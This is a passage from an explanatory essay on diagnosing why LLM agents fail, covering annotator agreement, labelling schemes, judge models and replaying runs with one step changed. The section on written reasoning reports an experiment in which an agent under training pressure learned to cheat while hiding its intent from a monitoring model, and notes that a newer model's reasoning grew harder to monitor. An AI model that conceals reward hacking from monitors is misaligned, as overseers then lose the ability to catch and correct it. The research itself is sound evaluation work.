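Annotators can report the same totals while disagreeing about many individual runs. Both annotators would report that 30% of the failures were reasoning failures, but they agreed on only 20 of the 40 runs that at least one of them labelled that way.

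Raw agreement is most misleading when one label is very common. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), two reviewers accepted or rejected each of 500 diagrams showing how a software fault had spread. They agreed on 97.4% of the diagrams, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.59. Each reviewer accepted about 97% of the diagrams, so they would have agreed on 93.6% by chance.

Kappa also measures agreement only on the question the annotators answered. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had people label the cause of each failure, but its published kappas (0.77–0.88) measure agreement on whether the agent completed the task. Deciding why a run failed is often harder. On τ²-bench, the three annotators in *TRAJDEBUG* agreed almost perfectly on the critical step (0.91 on Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two annotators), but had only fair agreement on one of the two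 category labels. In *ATBench* (2026), which covers unsafe runs, annotators matched the final label 82–86% of the time for the source of the risk, but only 60–72% of the time for how the agent failed.

Clearer labelling rules can help annotators agree. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), kappa was initially about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous boundary cases, and was between 0.61 and 0.79 in later checks. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, three experts labelled a sample of 50 runs and revised the categories over five rounds, reaching a kappa of 0.85. Evaluators who revise their rules this way should measure final agreement on runs the annotators haven't discussed, because otherwise the annotators may be remembering answers they settled on together.

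### Why agreement isn't proof

Annotators can agree on a label and still be wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compared labels with measurements of the agent's chance of success at different points in a run. A human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5 read 30 failed runs mixed with 10 successful ones, without knowing which were which. Both were careful not to find fault with successful runs, but most of their labels fell on steps where the agent's chance of success had already dropped or didn't change. Only one person took part, so the result may not hold for every careful reader.

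Evaluators can create failures deliberately so that they know the correct label for each one. *Diagnosing with Insights* starts from successful runs and makes each one fail by injecting a fault, such as an ignored instruction or an early stop. Its automated diagnosis located the fault in 28–54% of these cases, depending on the setup. Injected faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

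### The same failures under different schemes

Even when labels are consistent, the share of failures attributed to reasoning can differ between published schemes because they define reasoning differently. *Diagnosing with Insights* sorts failures into reasoning, control flow and action, according to where they appear in the run. Its reasoning group includes "insufficient context", where essential information is missing from the model's input. By the first of the four questions above, this is an access failure.

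In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) test whether agents ask for help when a task lacks information they need. They divide failures into tool use, alignment (pursuing the wrong goal or making things up) and logic, which they define as reasoning incorrectly from correct premises. This definition is close to the strict meaning of a reasoning failure. But the most common kind of logic failure in their results is applying wrong beliefs, and they attribute many of these failures to incorrect premises.

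In one condition of the study, the database tasks had missing, ambiguous or contradictory information, and the agent had no way to ask about it. The judge still labelled many of these runs as logic failures, and wrong beliefs made up 76% and 89% of those failures for the two GPT models. Some of these runs do show poor reasoning, because an agent that notices a gap should say so instead of guessing. But the test itself had caused access failures by leaving out facts. When the same models received all the information, they solved 86% of the database tasks within three attempts.

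Mazaheri and Mazaheri separate the source of an error from its effect, such as a wrong final state or a privacy leak. The source can be a wrong tool, a wrong argument, a missed constraint, a misread observation or a failure to recover, but they have no source category called "reasoning".

The four faulty cancellations at the airline desk would probably get these labels:

| What happened | *Diagnosing with Insights* | Trinh and colleagues | Mazaheri and Mazaheri (source) | Barke and colleagues |
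|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lookup returned a stale fare | Reasoning: wrong context | Logic, if wrong beliefs count | No good fit | No good fit |
| The model read the daughter's row | Reasoning: context miss | Logic, if wrong beliefs count | Misread observation | Misinterpretation of tool output |
| The model gave in to pleading | Reasoning: instruction not followed | Alignment | Missed constraint | Plan adherence failure |
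| The model decided correctly but issued the wrong call | Action mismatch | Tool use | Wrong tool | Plan adherence failure |

By the four questions above, one of the four failed runs is a reasoning failure. *Diagnosing with Insights* would report three. Trinh and colleagues' scheme gives none if a logic failure requires correct premises, and two if it can include wrong beliefs. Neither of those two is the run in which the agent gave in to pleading. All these counts describe the same runs, so a headline such as "75% of failures were reasoning failures" means little without the definitions.

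All four runs end in the same wrong final state, so it helps to label the source of a failure separately from its effect. A scheme that mixed the two could put all four under "forbidden cancellation" without recording the cause.

Two labelling schemes may differ even when one is based on the other. Mazaheri and Mazaheri say they adopted AgentRx's nine categories with minor changes in wording, but their list adds looping and trusting malicious content and has no category for system failures. Evaluators who want to compare results across two schemes should label the same sample of runs under both.

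### AgentRx: checking constraints before judging

The first version of the AgentRx benchmark, from February 2026, has 115 failed runs, and a later one has 170. Of the 115, 29 come from τ-bench's retail tasks, 44 from Magentic-One, and 42 from Flash, Microsoft's system for diagnosing incidents in its cloud services. Barke and colleagues marked the first unrecoverable failure in each run and assigned it one of nine categories. This took 42.7 hours in total, at 20 to 24 minutes per run, which matches a single reading of each run. They don't report how well annotators agreed, so the labels may contain unmeasured errors.

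To automate the work, AgentRx first converts each log into a common format. A model then writes constraints, which are conditions that a correct run should satisfy. Some come from the tool descriptions and the rulebook, and others from the task and the run so far. Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then hold. In one τ-bench run, the agent told a customer how many T-shirt options were available. The constraint's check counted the options in the tool's response and got a different number.

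AgentRx checks some constraints with code and others with a model. It lists every violation with the step and the evidence. A judge model, GPT-5 in the main experiments, then takes the run and this list as input, sometimes with yes-or-no questions for each category. It chooses the first step that is enough to explain the failure and gives it a category. The judge can dismiss violations as irrelevant or false.

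In the airline desk example, a guard could detect a cancellation, and the assertion could then require that the latest lookup show a flexible fare or insurance. This check would catch both the agent that read the wrong row and the agent that gave in to pleading, but it wouldn't tell them apart. It would miss the stale record, because the lookup returned "flexible".

Barke and colleagues compared AgentRx with a baseline in which the same judge got the category definitions and the annotators' procedure but no constraints. The table gives the best result for each measure, averaged over three repeats:

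| Runs | Step, baseline | Step, AgentRx | Category, baseline | Category, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (29) | 32.2% | 54.0% | 25.3% | 40.2% |
| Flash (42) | 80.9% | 83.3% | 53.9% | 60.3% |
| Magentic-One (44) | 31.8% | 31.8% | 36.4% | 37.1% |
| Magentic-One, up to 50 steps (27) | 42.0% | 46.9% | 39.5% | 44.4% |

The constraints clearly helped on τ-bench, where step accuracy rose by the equivalent of about six runs out of 29. Flash runs have a median of three steps, so finding the right step is much easier. The best step accuracy on Flash runs came from the yes-or-no questions without the constraints. On the full set of Magentic-One runs, adding the list of violations lowered step accuracy to about 25%.

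They also tested the judge from Who&When, after changing its prompt to ask for the first unrecoverable step. It found the right step in 17.2% of τ-bench runs, compared with 32.2% for the baseline. On Magentic-One, the comparison covered only the 16 runs in which the two datasets mark the same step, and both methods scored 56.3%. The Who&When judge used 16 times as many model calls as the baseline to reach that score.

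The paper's introduction and Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* report gains of 23.6 points in locating failures and 22.9 in identifying their causes, but the largest gains in the paper's main results are 21.8 and 14.9 points respectively, both on τ-bench. Even there, the judge at its best identified the cause correctly only about 40% of the time. AutoTriage agreed much better with people, but that comparison covered only whether the task or the agent was at fault.

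### When to let a model do the labelling

Judging one step at a time may help on long runs. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to find errors in runs on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. When GPT-5.4 read a whole run at once, 29% of the errors it reported were at steps where human annotators had also marked an error, compared with 82% when it judged each model call and tool call separately. The measure doesn't count errors the judge misses, and the paper comes from Deepchecks, which was testing its own framework. Judging steps separately can also miss problems that appear only across a run, such as repeating a failed search, so the framework adds checks of the whole run.

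Several models can label failed runs by vote, as in *ReCast* (2026). GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each chose the step that caused the failure in 1,496 runs. All three agreed on 766 runs, and two agreed on another 346. People labelled the remaining 384, about a quarter. Voting saves a lot of work, but people should also check a sample of the unanimous labels, because the models may make the same mistakes.

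Consistent labels from a judge model aren't enough to show that the labels are correct. Trinh and colleagues report a kappa of 0.928 between repeated judgements by the same model. People also reviewed random batches of its labels and refined the rules until they saw no systematic disagreement, but the paper gives no kappa between the judge and people.

The list of categories in a judge's prompt can also give away much of the answer. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri removed the list and asked for a diagnosis in free text, agreement with the intended labels fell by roughly 15 to 40 points for every model. The size of the drop is approximate, because a model generated the runs and labels, and converting the free text back into labels introduced some errors. The drop still suggests that choosing from a list is much easier than working out what went wrong.

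Before relying on a judge, evaluators should test it on runs that people have labelled independently and that were not used to write its prompt. Results for each category matter more than the average, because a judge could be good at spotting malformed tool calls and poor at telling misreading from bad reasoning.

### Labels that depend on written reasoning

Many labels depend on what the model wrote before it acted, and that text may not show what produced the action. *Diagnosing with Insights* labels an action mismatch by comparing a tool call with the written purpose of the previous step. Trinh and colleagues classified 9 of Claude Opus 4.6's 20 alignment failures on database tasks as submitting an answer despite explicit evidence that it was wrong. They report that, of the models they tested, only Claude wrote that a task was infeasible. A model that had the same problem but wrote less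 about it would probably get a different label.

A model's written reasoning can mislead in several ways. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an Anthropic study that traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model had invented a plausible argument for an answer it had been given, and only the internal trace revealed this. The paper also covers other work that found a model's answer often doesn't depend on most of its written reasoning, even when the text is long and plausible.

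The text an evaluator sees may also be incomplete. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that open-weight models' answers can differ from the reasoning they write beforehand. An evaluator who reads only the answers could therefore miss something that affected those answers.

Training can make an agent's written reasoning a worse guide to why a run failed. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* also describes an experiment in which a second model read an agent's reasoning to catch cheating. Under too much training pressure, the agent learned to cheat without revealing its intent in the text. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor, so labels based on written reasoning may become less reliable with newer models.

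METR argued in August 2025 that written reasoning can be highly informative even when it isn't fully faithful. It seems most likely to be informative on hard problems, where a model needs to write out intermediate results to reach the answer. It is less likely to be informative about a short decision such as cancelling a ticket, which a model could make without writing anything down.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents carried out the decisions they stated but often failed to draw the right conclusion from their own reasoning. If that holds more widely, a stated decision is fairly good evidence of what the agent will do, but the reasoning before it is weaker evidence of why the agent made that decision.

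Evaluators can measure how much the agent's written reasoning affects their labels by having two groups of annotators label the same runs. One group sees everything, and the other sees only the inputs, tool calls, results and messages to the customer. If the share of runs labelled as reasoning failures differs by much more than it does between two groups with the same information, the written reasoning is influencing the labels.

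Hiding the text also makes some failures impossible to tell apart. If the customer pleaded in both runs, the agent that read the wrong row and the agent that gave in to the pleading would leave the same record, which would show the mother's basic economy fare on the screen followed by a cancellation. The annotators should label both runs as undetermined, and the evaluator can test the two explanations by adding a plain transcription of the screen.

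## Replaying a failed run with one step changed

A label records where a reader thinks a run went wrong. An evaluator can test that judgement by restoring the run to the suspected step, changing that step, and letting the agent continue. If the agent usually succeeds with the change and usually fails without it, the step affected the result.

### The decisive error

Who&When, a dataset of failed runs from May 2025, asks which agent and which step caused each failure, and defines the cause by what a correction would have achieved. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write the definition formally. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if a run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let *τ*ᵢ be the run that would have followed if someone had corrected step *i* and the agents had carried on from there. In a failed run, step *i* is a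 decisive error if

*Z*(*τ*ᵢ) = 0

Several steps can meet this condition, so the dataset takes the earliest:

decisive step = min {*i* : *Z*(*τ*ᵢ) = 0}

When the airline agent misread the mother's fare and cancelled her ticket, correcting either the misreading or the cancellation call would have saved the run. The rule picks the misreading, which seems right because the misreading caused the call. AgentRx's rule picks the first error the agent didn't recover from, whether or not correcting it would have saved the run.

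The definition doesn't specify what the corrected step should contain, even though a helpful enough correction could save a run from almost any point. It also treats the result as certain, but an agent that continues several times from the same point may sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

### Finding the step by reading

Who&When has 184 runs by teams of agents. Of these, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and 126 from teams that an algorithm assembled. Experts read the logs over several rounds and agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step. The dataset's three prompting methods identified the right agent in 28–60% of runs, but the right step in only 5–18%.

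Liao and colleagues try to improve on this by tracing how errors spread. They have a model turn the log into a graph that shows which steps used information from earlier ones. It then works backward from the wrong answer to find where an error entered, and also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating something that doesn't work. The two searches produce at most four candidates, and the model judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed.

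In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked current models to find the error. The table compares the results. Its last two rows seem to be based on only 28 hand-crafted and 63 generated runs.

| Method | Right agent, hand-crafted | Right agent, generated | Right step, hand-crafted | Right step, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
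| Random choice | 12% | 29% | 4% | 19% |
| Original prompting methods | 34–48% | 28–60% | 5–7% | 16–18% |
| Error-propagation method with GPT-4o | 74% | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | 68% | 65% | 36% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly | 82% | 67% | 36% | 51% |

On the generated runs, which are short, the original methods found the right step no more often than random choice. The error-propagation method does far better, but on the hand-crafted runs it beats the previous best method by 3.45 points, or two runs out of 58. Newer models do about as well with a plain prompt. Zheng and colleagues see no clear trend with model capability, but in their results the commercial models found the right step in 25–39% of hand-crafted runs and the small open models in at most 11%.

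Zheng and colleagues also argue that a model's internal activations contain more information about the error than its answers do. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to pick out the failing step from those activations. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe found the step in 48% of generated runs, while the best prompt found it in 14%. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled runs, and it may partly have learned which kinds of step annotators tend to blame. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found shortcuts of this kind in several datasets. On one dataset, a classifier that read a single turn at a time, and so couldn't check it against the rest of the run, did as well as GPT-4.1.

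A deeper problem is that all these scores measure agreement with people's opinions about what a correction would have done. Liao and colleagues call their last stage counterfactual verification, but they replay nothing and rely on a model's opinion instead. People's opinions often differ. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three annotators marked the steps that contributed to each failure. All three marked the same step in only 16.2% of cases, and 56.1% of the marked steps were chosen by just one annotator. The annotators for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a later dataset with fuller logs, discussed doubtful runs until everyone agreed, but reaching agreement this way doesn't make the answers less doubtful.

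Other successors create failures whose cause is known. *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injecting one error. *AgenTracer* combines injected faults with replays of corrected failures. But the single-turn classifier in *Auditing Failure Attribution* did better than GPT-4.1 on injected errors and worse on natural failures, so results on one kind of failure may not carry over to the other.

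### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses experiments to look for the cause of a failure. It treats a run as a causal model, a set of variables in which each depends on earlier ones. Each action depends on the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions, all the messages so far and chance. At the end of the run, a function scores the outcome from 0 to 1.

An evaluator can intervene on this model in five ways: draw the action again, force a particular action, replace the observation, edit the history, or switch to another model. Drawing again changes nothing except the luck of the draw, and Shah uses it to locate the cause:

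1. Keep all the actions before step *k* as recorded.
2. Let the same model choose again at step *k* and continue to the end.
3. Repeat this many times and record the share of bad outcomes.
4. Compare that share with the recorded outcome and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.
5. Do the same for every other step.

The size of the effect can't identify the cause by itself, because drawing an early step again also redraws everything after it. Suppose the airline agent looks up the reservation, decides to make an exception for a pleading customer, cancels the ticket and writes a confirmation. Twenty replays from each step might give these results:

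| Step drawn again | Runs that end in a correct refusal |
|---|---|
| Looks up the reservation | 12 of 20 |
| Decides to make an exception | 12 of 20 |
| Issues the cancellation | 0 of 20 |
| Writes the confirmation | 0 of 20 |

The lookup was harmless, but replaying from it gives the agent another chance to decide whether to make an exception. Shah's rule is therefore to pick the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero, which here is the decision to make the exception. Choosing again at a later step no longer saves the run.

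The rule's result can depend on the number of replays. If the agent reconsidered the cancellation once in 50 attempts, 20 replays would probably miss it. A thousand replays would detect it, and the rule would then attribute the failure to the cancellation call. Evaluators could avoid this by deciding in advance how large an effect has to be to count.

Resampling a step also finds only errors that the agent doesn't make every time. If the lookup tool returned a stale record, the model might read "flexible" and cancel in all 20 replays, and no step would show an effect. The same would happen if the model consistently misapplied the rule. To tell these two causes apart, the evaluator has to replace the observation.

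Shah validated the method only on synthetic models with known causes. In one, the middle step of three decided the outcome, and the rule found it. In another, the run failed only if two steps both went wrong. Each step looked fully responsible when judged alone, but the Shapley average gave them 0.44 and 0.45, close to an even split of the true total of 0.91. These tests show that the calculations recover a cause when the model of the run is right, but not how well the method works on real agents. Shah also leaves out real tools with side effects.

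### Correcting the observation or the inference

Changing one thing at a time can settle a case that annotators had to leave undetermined. For example, it can help show whether the agent cancelled the mother's ticket because it read the daughter's row or because it gave in to pleading.

Suppose step 3 was the lookup that returned the screen with both tickets. The evaluator restores the run to just after that step and lets the agent continue 20 times with the screen as recorded. The agent correctly refuses in 2 of the 20. The evaluator then replaces the screen with a plain transcription of the same facts, and the agent refuses in 14 of 20.

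gain = 14/20 − 2/20 = 0.60

standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3/20 + 0.1 × 0.9/20) ≈ 0.12

The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 0.36 to 0.84. Newcombe's formula, which is better suited to small samples, gives 0.30 to 0.77. Either way, presenting the facts more clearly made a large difference.

For comparison, the evaluator leaves the screen unchanged and corrects the inference by adding a sentence such as "a basic economy ticket without insurance does not qualify, whatever the customer's reasons". The evaluator must not mention which fare the mother has, because that would also correct the reading.

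| Gain from transcribing the screen | Gain from supplying the inference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | The agent misread the screen |
| Small | Large | It read the screen correctly and reasoned badly |
| Large | Large | Either correction is enough, perhaps because the added sentence makes the agent reread the screen |
| Small | Small | Both errors are present, or the cause lies elsewhere |

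If the agent refuses in 3 of 20 replays with the inference supplied, the gain is 0.05, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.25. The gains from the two corrections differ by 0.55 (0.30 to 0.80), so misreading is probably the main cause. If the agent had instead refused in 8 of 20, the difference would be 0.30, with an interval from about 0.01 to 0.59, and twenty replays would barely be enough to tell which correction helped more.

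The agent still cancelled in 6 of the 20 replays with the transcription. In those, it probably read the fare correctly but gave in to the pleading, an error that the misreading had hidden in the original run. A fourth set of replays with both corrections would test this.

The corrected inference has to be one that the observation supports, so with a stale record there is no inference to correct.

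Where the evaluator puts the added sentence also matters. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment that moved wrong claims, word for word, from a model's own thoughts to a message from a user, a tool or its memory. The model then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. The effect of a correct sentence may likewise depend on whether it appears as the agent's own thought or as a message from someone else.

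### Recoveries that would have happened anyway

The 20 replays with the screen as recorded are essential because agents sometimes succeed on a second try without any correction. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) builds this comparison into a benchmark for models that diagnose failures. The failed runs come from a simulated back office for an online shop. The diagnosing model reads a run and picks one step and a replacement action. The benchmark restores the run to that step, checks that every earlier observation matches the recording, and lets the original agent continue five times from the replacement action. It then takes the success rate of these continuations and subtracts the success rate of five others that keep the agent's original action.

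Canale and Soulis selected failures that looked stable, in which agents restarted at their first irreversible action had recovered only 3.5% of the time. Yet when the benchmark picked a step at random and kept the original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. An evaluator therefore has to measure the baseline at the same step as the correction.

Without a baseline, useless corrections can look effective. According to *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), a method called DoVer accepts a correction if two of three replays succeed. For an agent that would recover 27.7% of the time anyway, a correction that does nothing passes this test about 19% of the time.

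In one run, an agent paid a customer compensation for late deliveries, but its email to her or him was missing or incomplete according to the checker. Thirteen models diagnosed the failure:

| Models | Replacement action | Success with it | Success with original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | A different email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Two | A different email at step 43 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
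| Two | Looking up a particular order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| One | Looking up another order at step 34 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| One | A different refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Which step is the decisive error here depends on how many replays must succeed. If three in five is enough, it is step 34 under the earliest-step rule, but the most reliable repair is at step 43. These differences are uncertain because each step was replayed only five times.

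Grok 4.7 did best on the 62 failures, raising the success rate by 51.3 points, but none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Choosing the same step as the other models was only loosely related to repairing the run. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the others most often but ranked eighth at repairs. Canale and Soulis also cite a finding that always blaming the last step is right 67–96% of the time on existing datasets. When they forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change only the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

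A successful repair shows where the run could still be saved, but not what kind of error the agent made. Many successful repairs made the agent open a document or image it had skipped. The original failures were access failures, but the agent's decision not to look may have been bad reasoning.

### Retesting the operation alone

It takes less work to test the failed operation on its own, outside the run. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) studied 142 failed runs and found agents getting simple operations wrong, such as comparing prices or averaging a list of times. When the researchers gave the model only the information the operation needed, it consistently got the answer right. Models also applied a task's rules correctly when they saw those rules in isolation. Song and colleagues attribute the failures to distracting material in the model's context rather than to an intrinsic limit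 of the model.

They give no counts for these retests, and the results could have explanations other than distraction. A model that miscalculates an average once in ten attempts will usually get it right when asked again, with or without the surrounding text. The isolated version also makes the task easier by specifying the operation and the relevant numbers. It may also let the model write out more of its working, if the model had to put its answer straight into a tool call during the run.

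An evaluator can separate these explanations by running the same step several times under each of these conditions:

| Condition | What fewer errors than in the full context would suggest |
|---|---|
| Full context, unchanged | (baseline) |
| Full context, with the relevant facts repeated at the end | The model had trouble finding or keeping track of the facts |
| Irrelevant material replaced by neutral text of the same length | The content was distracting, not just the length |
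| The operation and its facts alone | Something in the context or the original request caused the errors |

If the model rarely errs when rerun with the full, unchanged context, the original failure was probably a random slip. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four ways to edit an agent's history, including the use of length-matched neutral text. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) edits the context at a single decision point to find out whether information was missing, degraded, buried or polluted by other material.

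Suppose the model fails in 16 of 20 attempts in the full context and in none of 20 when given the problem alone. On Smith's account, a capacity shows in what an agent does across a range of similar cases. This model fails in most of the long-context cases, so its capacity for short problems does not extend to long contexts. Song and colleagues imply instead that the capacity is intact and the model exercised it badly.

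It seems a weak defense of the model to compare the surrounding text to the scientist who interferes with Blanking John's brain, whom Smith sets aside. Long conversations and crowded screens are part of the agent's normal work, and an airline can't set them aside. But if the model failed in only 2 of the 20 full-context attempts, "a capacity badly exercised" would be a fair description of the original error.

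The isolated result still helps in choosing a repair, since the model does not need to be taught how to average. Song and colleagues changed the tools so that they did the sorting, calculations and rule checks. Across 30 airline tasks, GPT-4.1's errors in processing tool output fell from five to two. Its rule violations stayed at three, even though the tools now indicated which reservations it could change. The numbers are small, but they give little reason to think that distraction caused the rule violations. Some of those three may be new, because removing one error can expose another. Failures to follow the user's instructions rose from none to two on the same tasks.

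### Two errors, each enough to fail

A run may have no decisive error even though the agent made mistakes. For example, an agent might misread the fare as flexible, but would also give in to pleading if it read the fare correctly. Correcting only the misreading still leads to a cancellation, and so does only telling the agent to ignore the pleading. Neither error is therefore decisive by the definition, and replays that change one step at a time won't reveal a cause.

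The second error may not occur every time. If the agent gives in to pleading in 80% of replays, correcting the misreading alone makes the other 20% succeed. An evaluator who sees such a small gain should try both corrections together before concluding that the misreading hardly mattered. Of the 62 failures in *ReplayRCA*, five were not fixed by any model's single replacement action, and some of these may have needed two.

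When a failure requires two errors, correcting either one makes the run succeed. Both errors are then decisive, and the earliest-step rule attributes the failure to one of them only because it came first.

### Corrections that reveal the answer

A correction can save a run by giving the agent instructions to follow. *Repairs for Whom?* notes that the corrections in *AgenTracer* come from a model that was shown the right answer. If the answer leaks into the correction, the agent may succeed after a correction at almost any step, and the earliest-step rule will tend to attribute the failure to a step near the beginning.

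Canale and Soulis limit this by allowing only one replacement action and deleting any free-text explanation from it, so that the diagnosing model can't send the agent a plan. But the action can still do part of the agent's work. In the late-delivery run, one of the successful replacement emails included an amount in euros in its subject line. The replay shows that a better email fixed the run, but it doesn't show why the agent wrote a bad one.

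An evaluator can check for leaks by supplying the same information at a step not suspected of causing the failure. If replays then succeed just as often, the information explains the success better than the choice of step does.

### Environments that cannot be reset exactly

Replaying a run also requires the evaluator to restore the agent's situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with saved copies of 24 states in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed program in place of the model. Continuations from restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined which calls failed. Saving that position removed the differences.

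The final grades were the same throughout, so an evaluator who checked only those would have missed the problem. It is unclear how much such differences would affect a real model. Evaluators should still compare restored runs with the original, since restored copies can all share the same fault. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) similarly separates which reconstructed contexts are fit for replay from whether the diagnosis is accurate.

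The model also adds variation. Commercial services can return different answers to the same input even with deliberate randomness turned off, according to Shah, while a local model running one request at a time with a fixed seed can reproduce its answers exactly. An evaluator using a hosted model therefore has to compare success rates over many replays.

An evaluator can still compare two corrections after an inexact reset if both start from the same restored copy. The difference between their results is valid for that copy, but it may not explain the original run.

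Runs on live systems are harder to replay because a sent email can't be recalled and a website may have changed since. The agent's history also has to match the state of the world. If the evaluator edits the history to show a refusal while the airline's database still shows a cancelled ticket, the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen. The evaluator has to restart before the cancellation or restore the ticket when editing the history.

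## Systems in which no single agent holds the reasons

The four kinds of failure are defined for a single agent that receives information, reads it and acts on it. Many systems divide this work among several models, and the diagnosis then depends on which part of the system counts as the agent.

Suppose the airline desk uses two models. A lookup model opens the reservation and writes a one-line report, and a desk model, which receives only the report, applies the rule. The lookup model correctly reads that the mother has a basic economy ticket without insurance. It also finds that she booked with her daughter, infers that the daughter's flexible fare covers them both, and reports "flexible fare". The desk model then cancels the mother's ticket.

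| Unit | What it had | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup model | The true record | Reasoning failure |
| Desk model | A false report | Access failure |
| Both models together | The true record | Reasoning failure |

All three diagnoses are correct, although they describe the same cancellation.

The pair can also fail without an obvious mistake by either model, even when they have every fact they need between them. The desk model might ask only for the fare, relying on the lookup model to mention anything that would prevent a cancellation. The lookup model answers "basic economy" and doesn't mention the missing insurance, because most customers have none. The desk model takes this to mean that nothing prevents a cancellation, and cancels.

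In a forecasting pipeline described in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later stages produced a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had supplied any substantial evidence. The later stages could have detected that they lacked good evidence, so their failure was partly one of reasoning. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, and concludes that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system.

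### A fact lost in a summary

A single model can be in the same position as the pair. When a conversation gets too long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. Early on, the model might read the mother's record and tell her that she doesn't qualify. Later, the harness summarises this as "customer wants to cancel because her plans changed", and the model cancels the ticket. The deciding fact was missing from the model's context, so this is an access failure of the model at that moment. But the system had used that fact earlier, and it is unclear whether the system still possessed the reason to refuse.

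The answer depends partly on what happened to the original text. If the harness deleted it, nothing in the system can use it any more. If the harness saved it in a file that the model can open, the system arguably still possesses the reason by Jenkin's standard, because the model can use it. But a model that doesn't know about the file can use it only in a very weak sense. An evaluator could replay the run from the summary and add a reminder that the full record is in the file. If the agent then opens the file and refuses, the fact was usable in the original run and the agent failed to look for it.

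The model may also have written the summary itself. If so, it had the whole record in its context when it left out the fact that decided the case, which was a bad judgement about what mattered. It then lacked that fact when it cancelled.

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives an exact condition for a summary to keep enough information. Let *C*(*x*) be the set of actions that are valid in situation *x*, and let *φ*(*x*) be the summary of that situation. A check that sees only the summary can judge every proposed action correctly only if

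*φ*(*x*) = *φ*(*x*′) implies *C*(*x*) = *C*(*x*′)

Any two situations with the same summary must allow the same actions. The summary "basic economy, wants to cancel" breaks this rule because it fits both an insured customer, who may cancel, and an uninsured one, who may not. Leaving out why the customer's plans changed doesn't break it.

An evaluator can apply this condition without deciding what the system possessed, but has to know which facts the rules depend on. Heng proves that finding the smallest sufficient set of facts is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. A sufficient set that is not the smallest is easier to find. In simulated purchasing projects whose rules changed over time, an automated search kept a sufficient set at 28% of the cost of keeping everything.

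An inadequate summary doesn't fully excuse the agent. Looking up the ticket again makes sense whether or not the customer is insured, so an agent that cancels without looking may also have reasoned badly.

### Jenkin on minds with closed-off parts

People can also have information in one part of the mind that another part can't reach. Jenkin calls a mental system informationally encapsulated if it can use only the information stored inside it. Vision is largely like this, which is why a pencil in a glass of water still looks bent to someone who understands refraction. An encapsulated failure occurs when such a barrier keeps someone from responding to a reason. Jenkin asks whether these failures make human beliefs irrational, and compares three answers.

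*Lenience* is the view that beliefs don't have to respond to reasons that lie behind a barrier. One argument for it is that people are responsible only for what they can choose or control, and nobody chooses the structure of their own mind. Another is that "ought" implies "can", so a belief that cannot respond to a reason isn't required to.

Jenkin thinks Lenience excuses too much. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He may have formed these beliefs in different settings, such as walking and reading a map, and so never compared them. The beliefs still seem clearly irrational. Their inconsistency is only part of the fault. If Lewis had changed them at random and happened to end up with a consistent and correct set, he would still have ignored his reasons.

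Under Lenience, people also get no credit for perceptual skill they have developed. A chess master sees at a glance that castling is possible because, through years of practice, knowledge of the rules has come to shape what the master sees. An amateur may know the same rules and have played long enough to acquire this skill, but still overlook the move. Jenkin judges the master's automatic belief rational and the amateur's irrational, and Lenience can't explain the difference.

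*Austerity* is the view that beliefs must respond to reasons equally strictly with or without a barrier. Its defenders argue that the structure of a person's mind provides no excuse because it is part of that person, unlike an outside force such as coercion.

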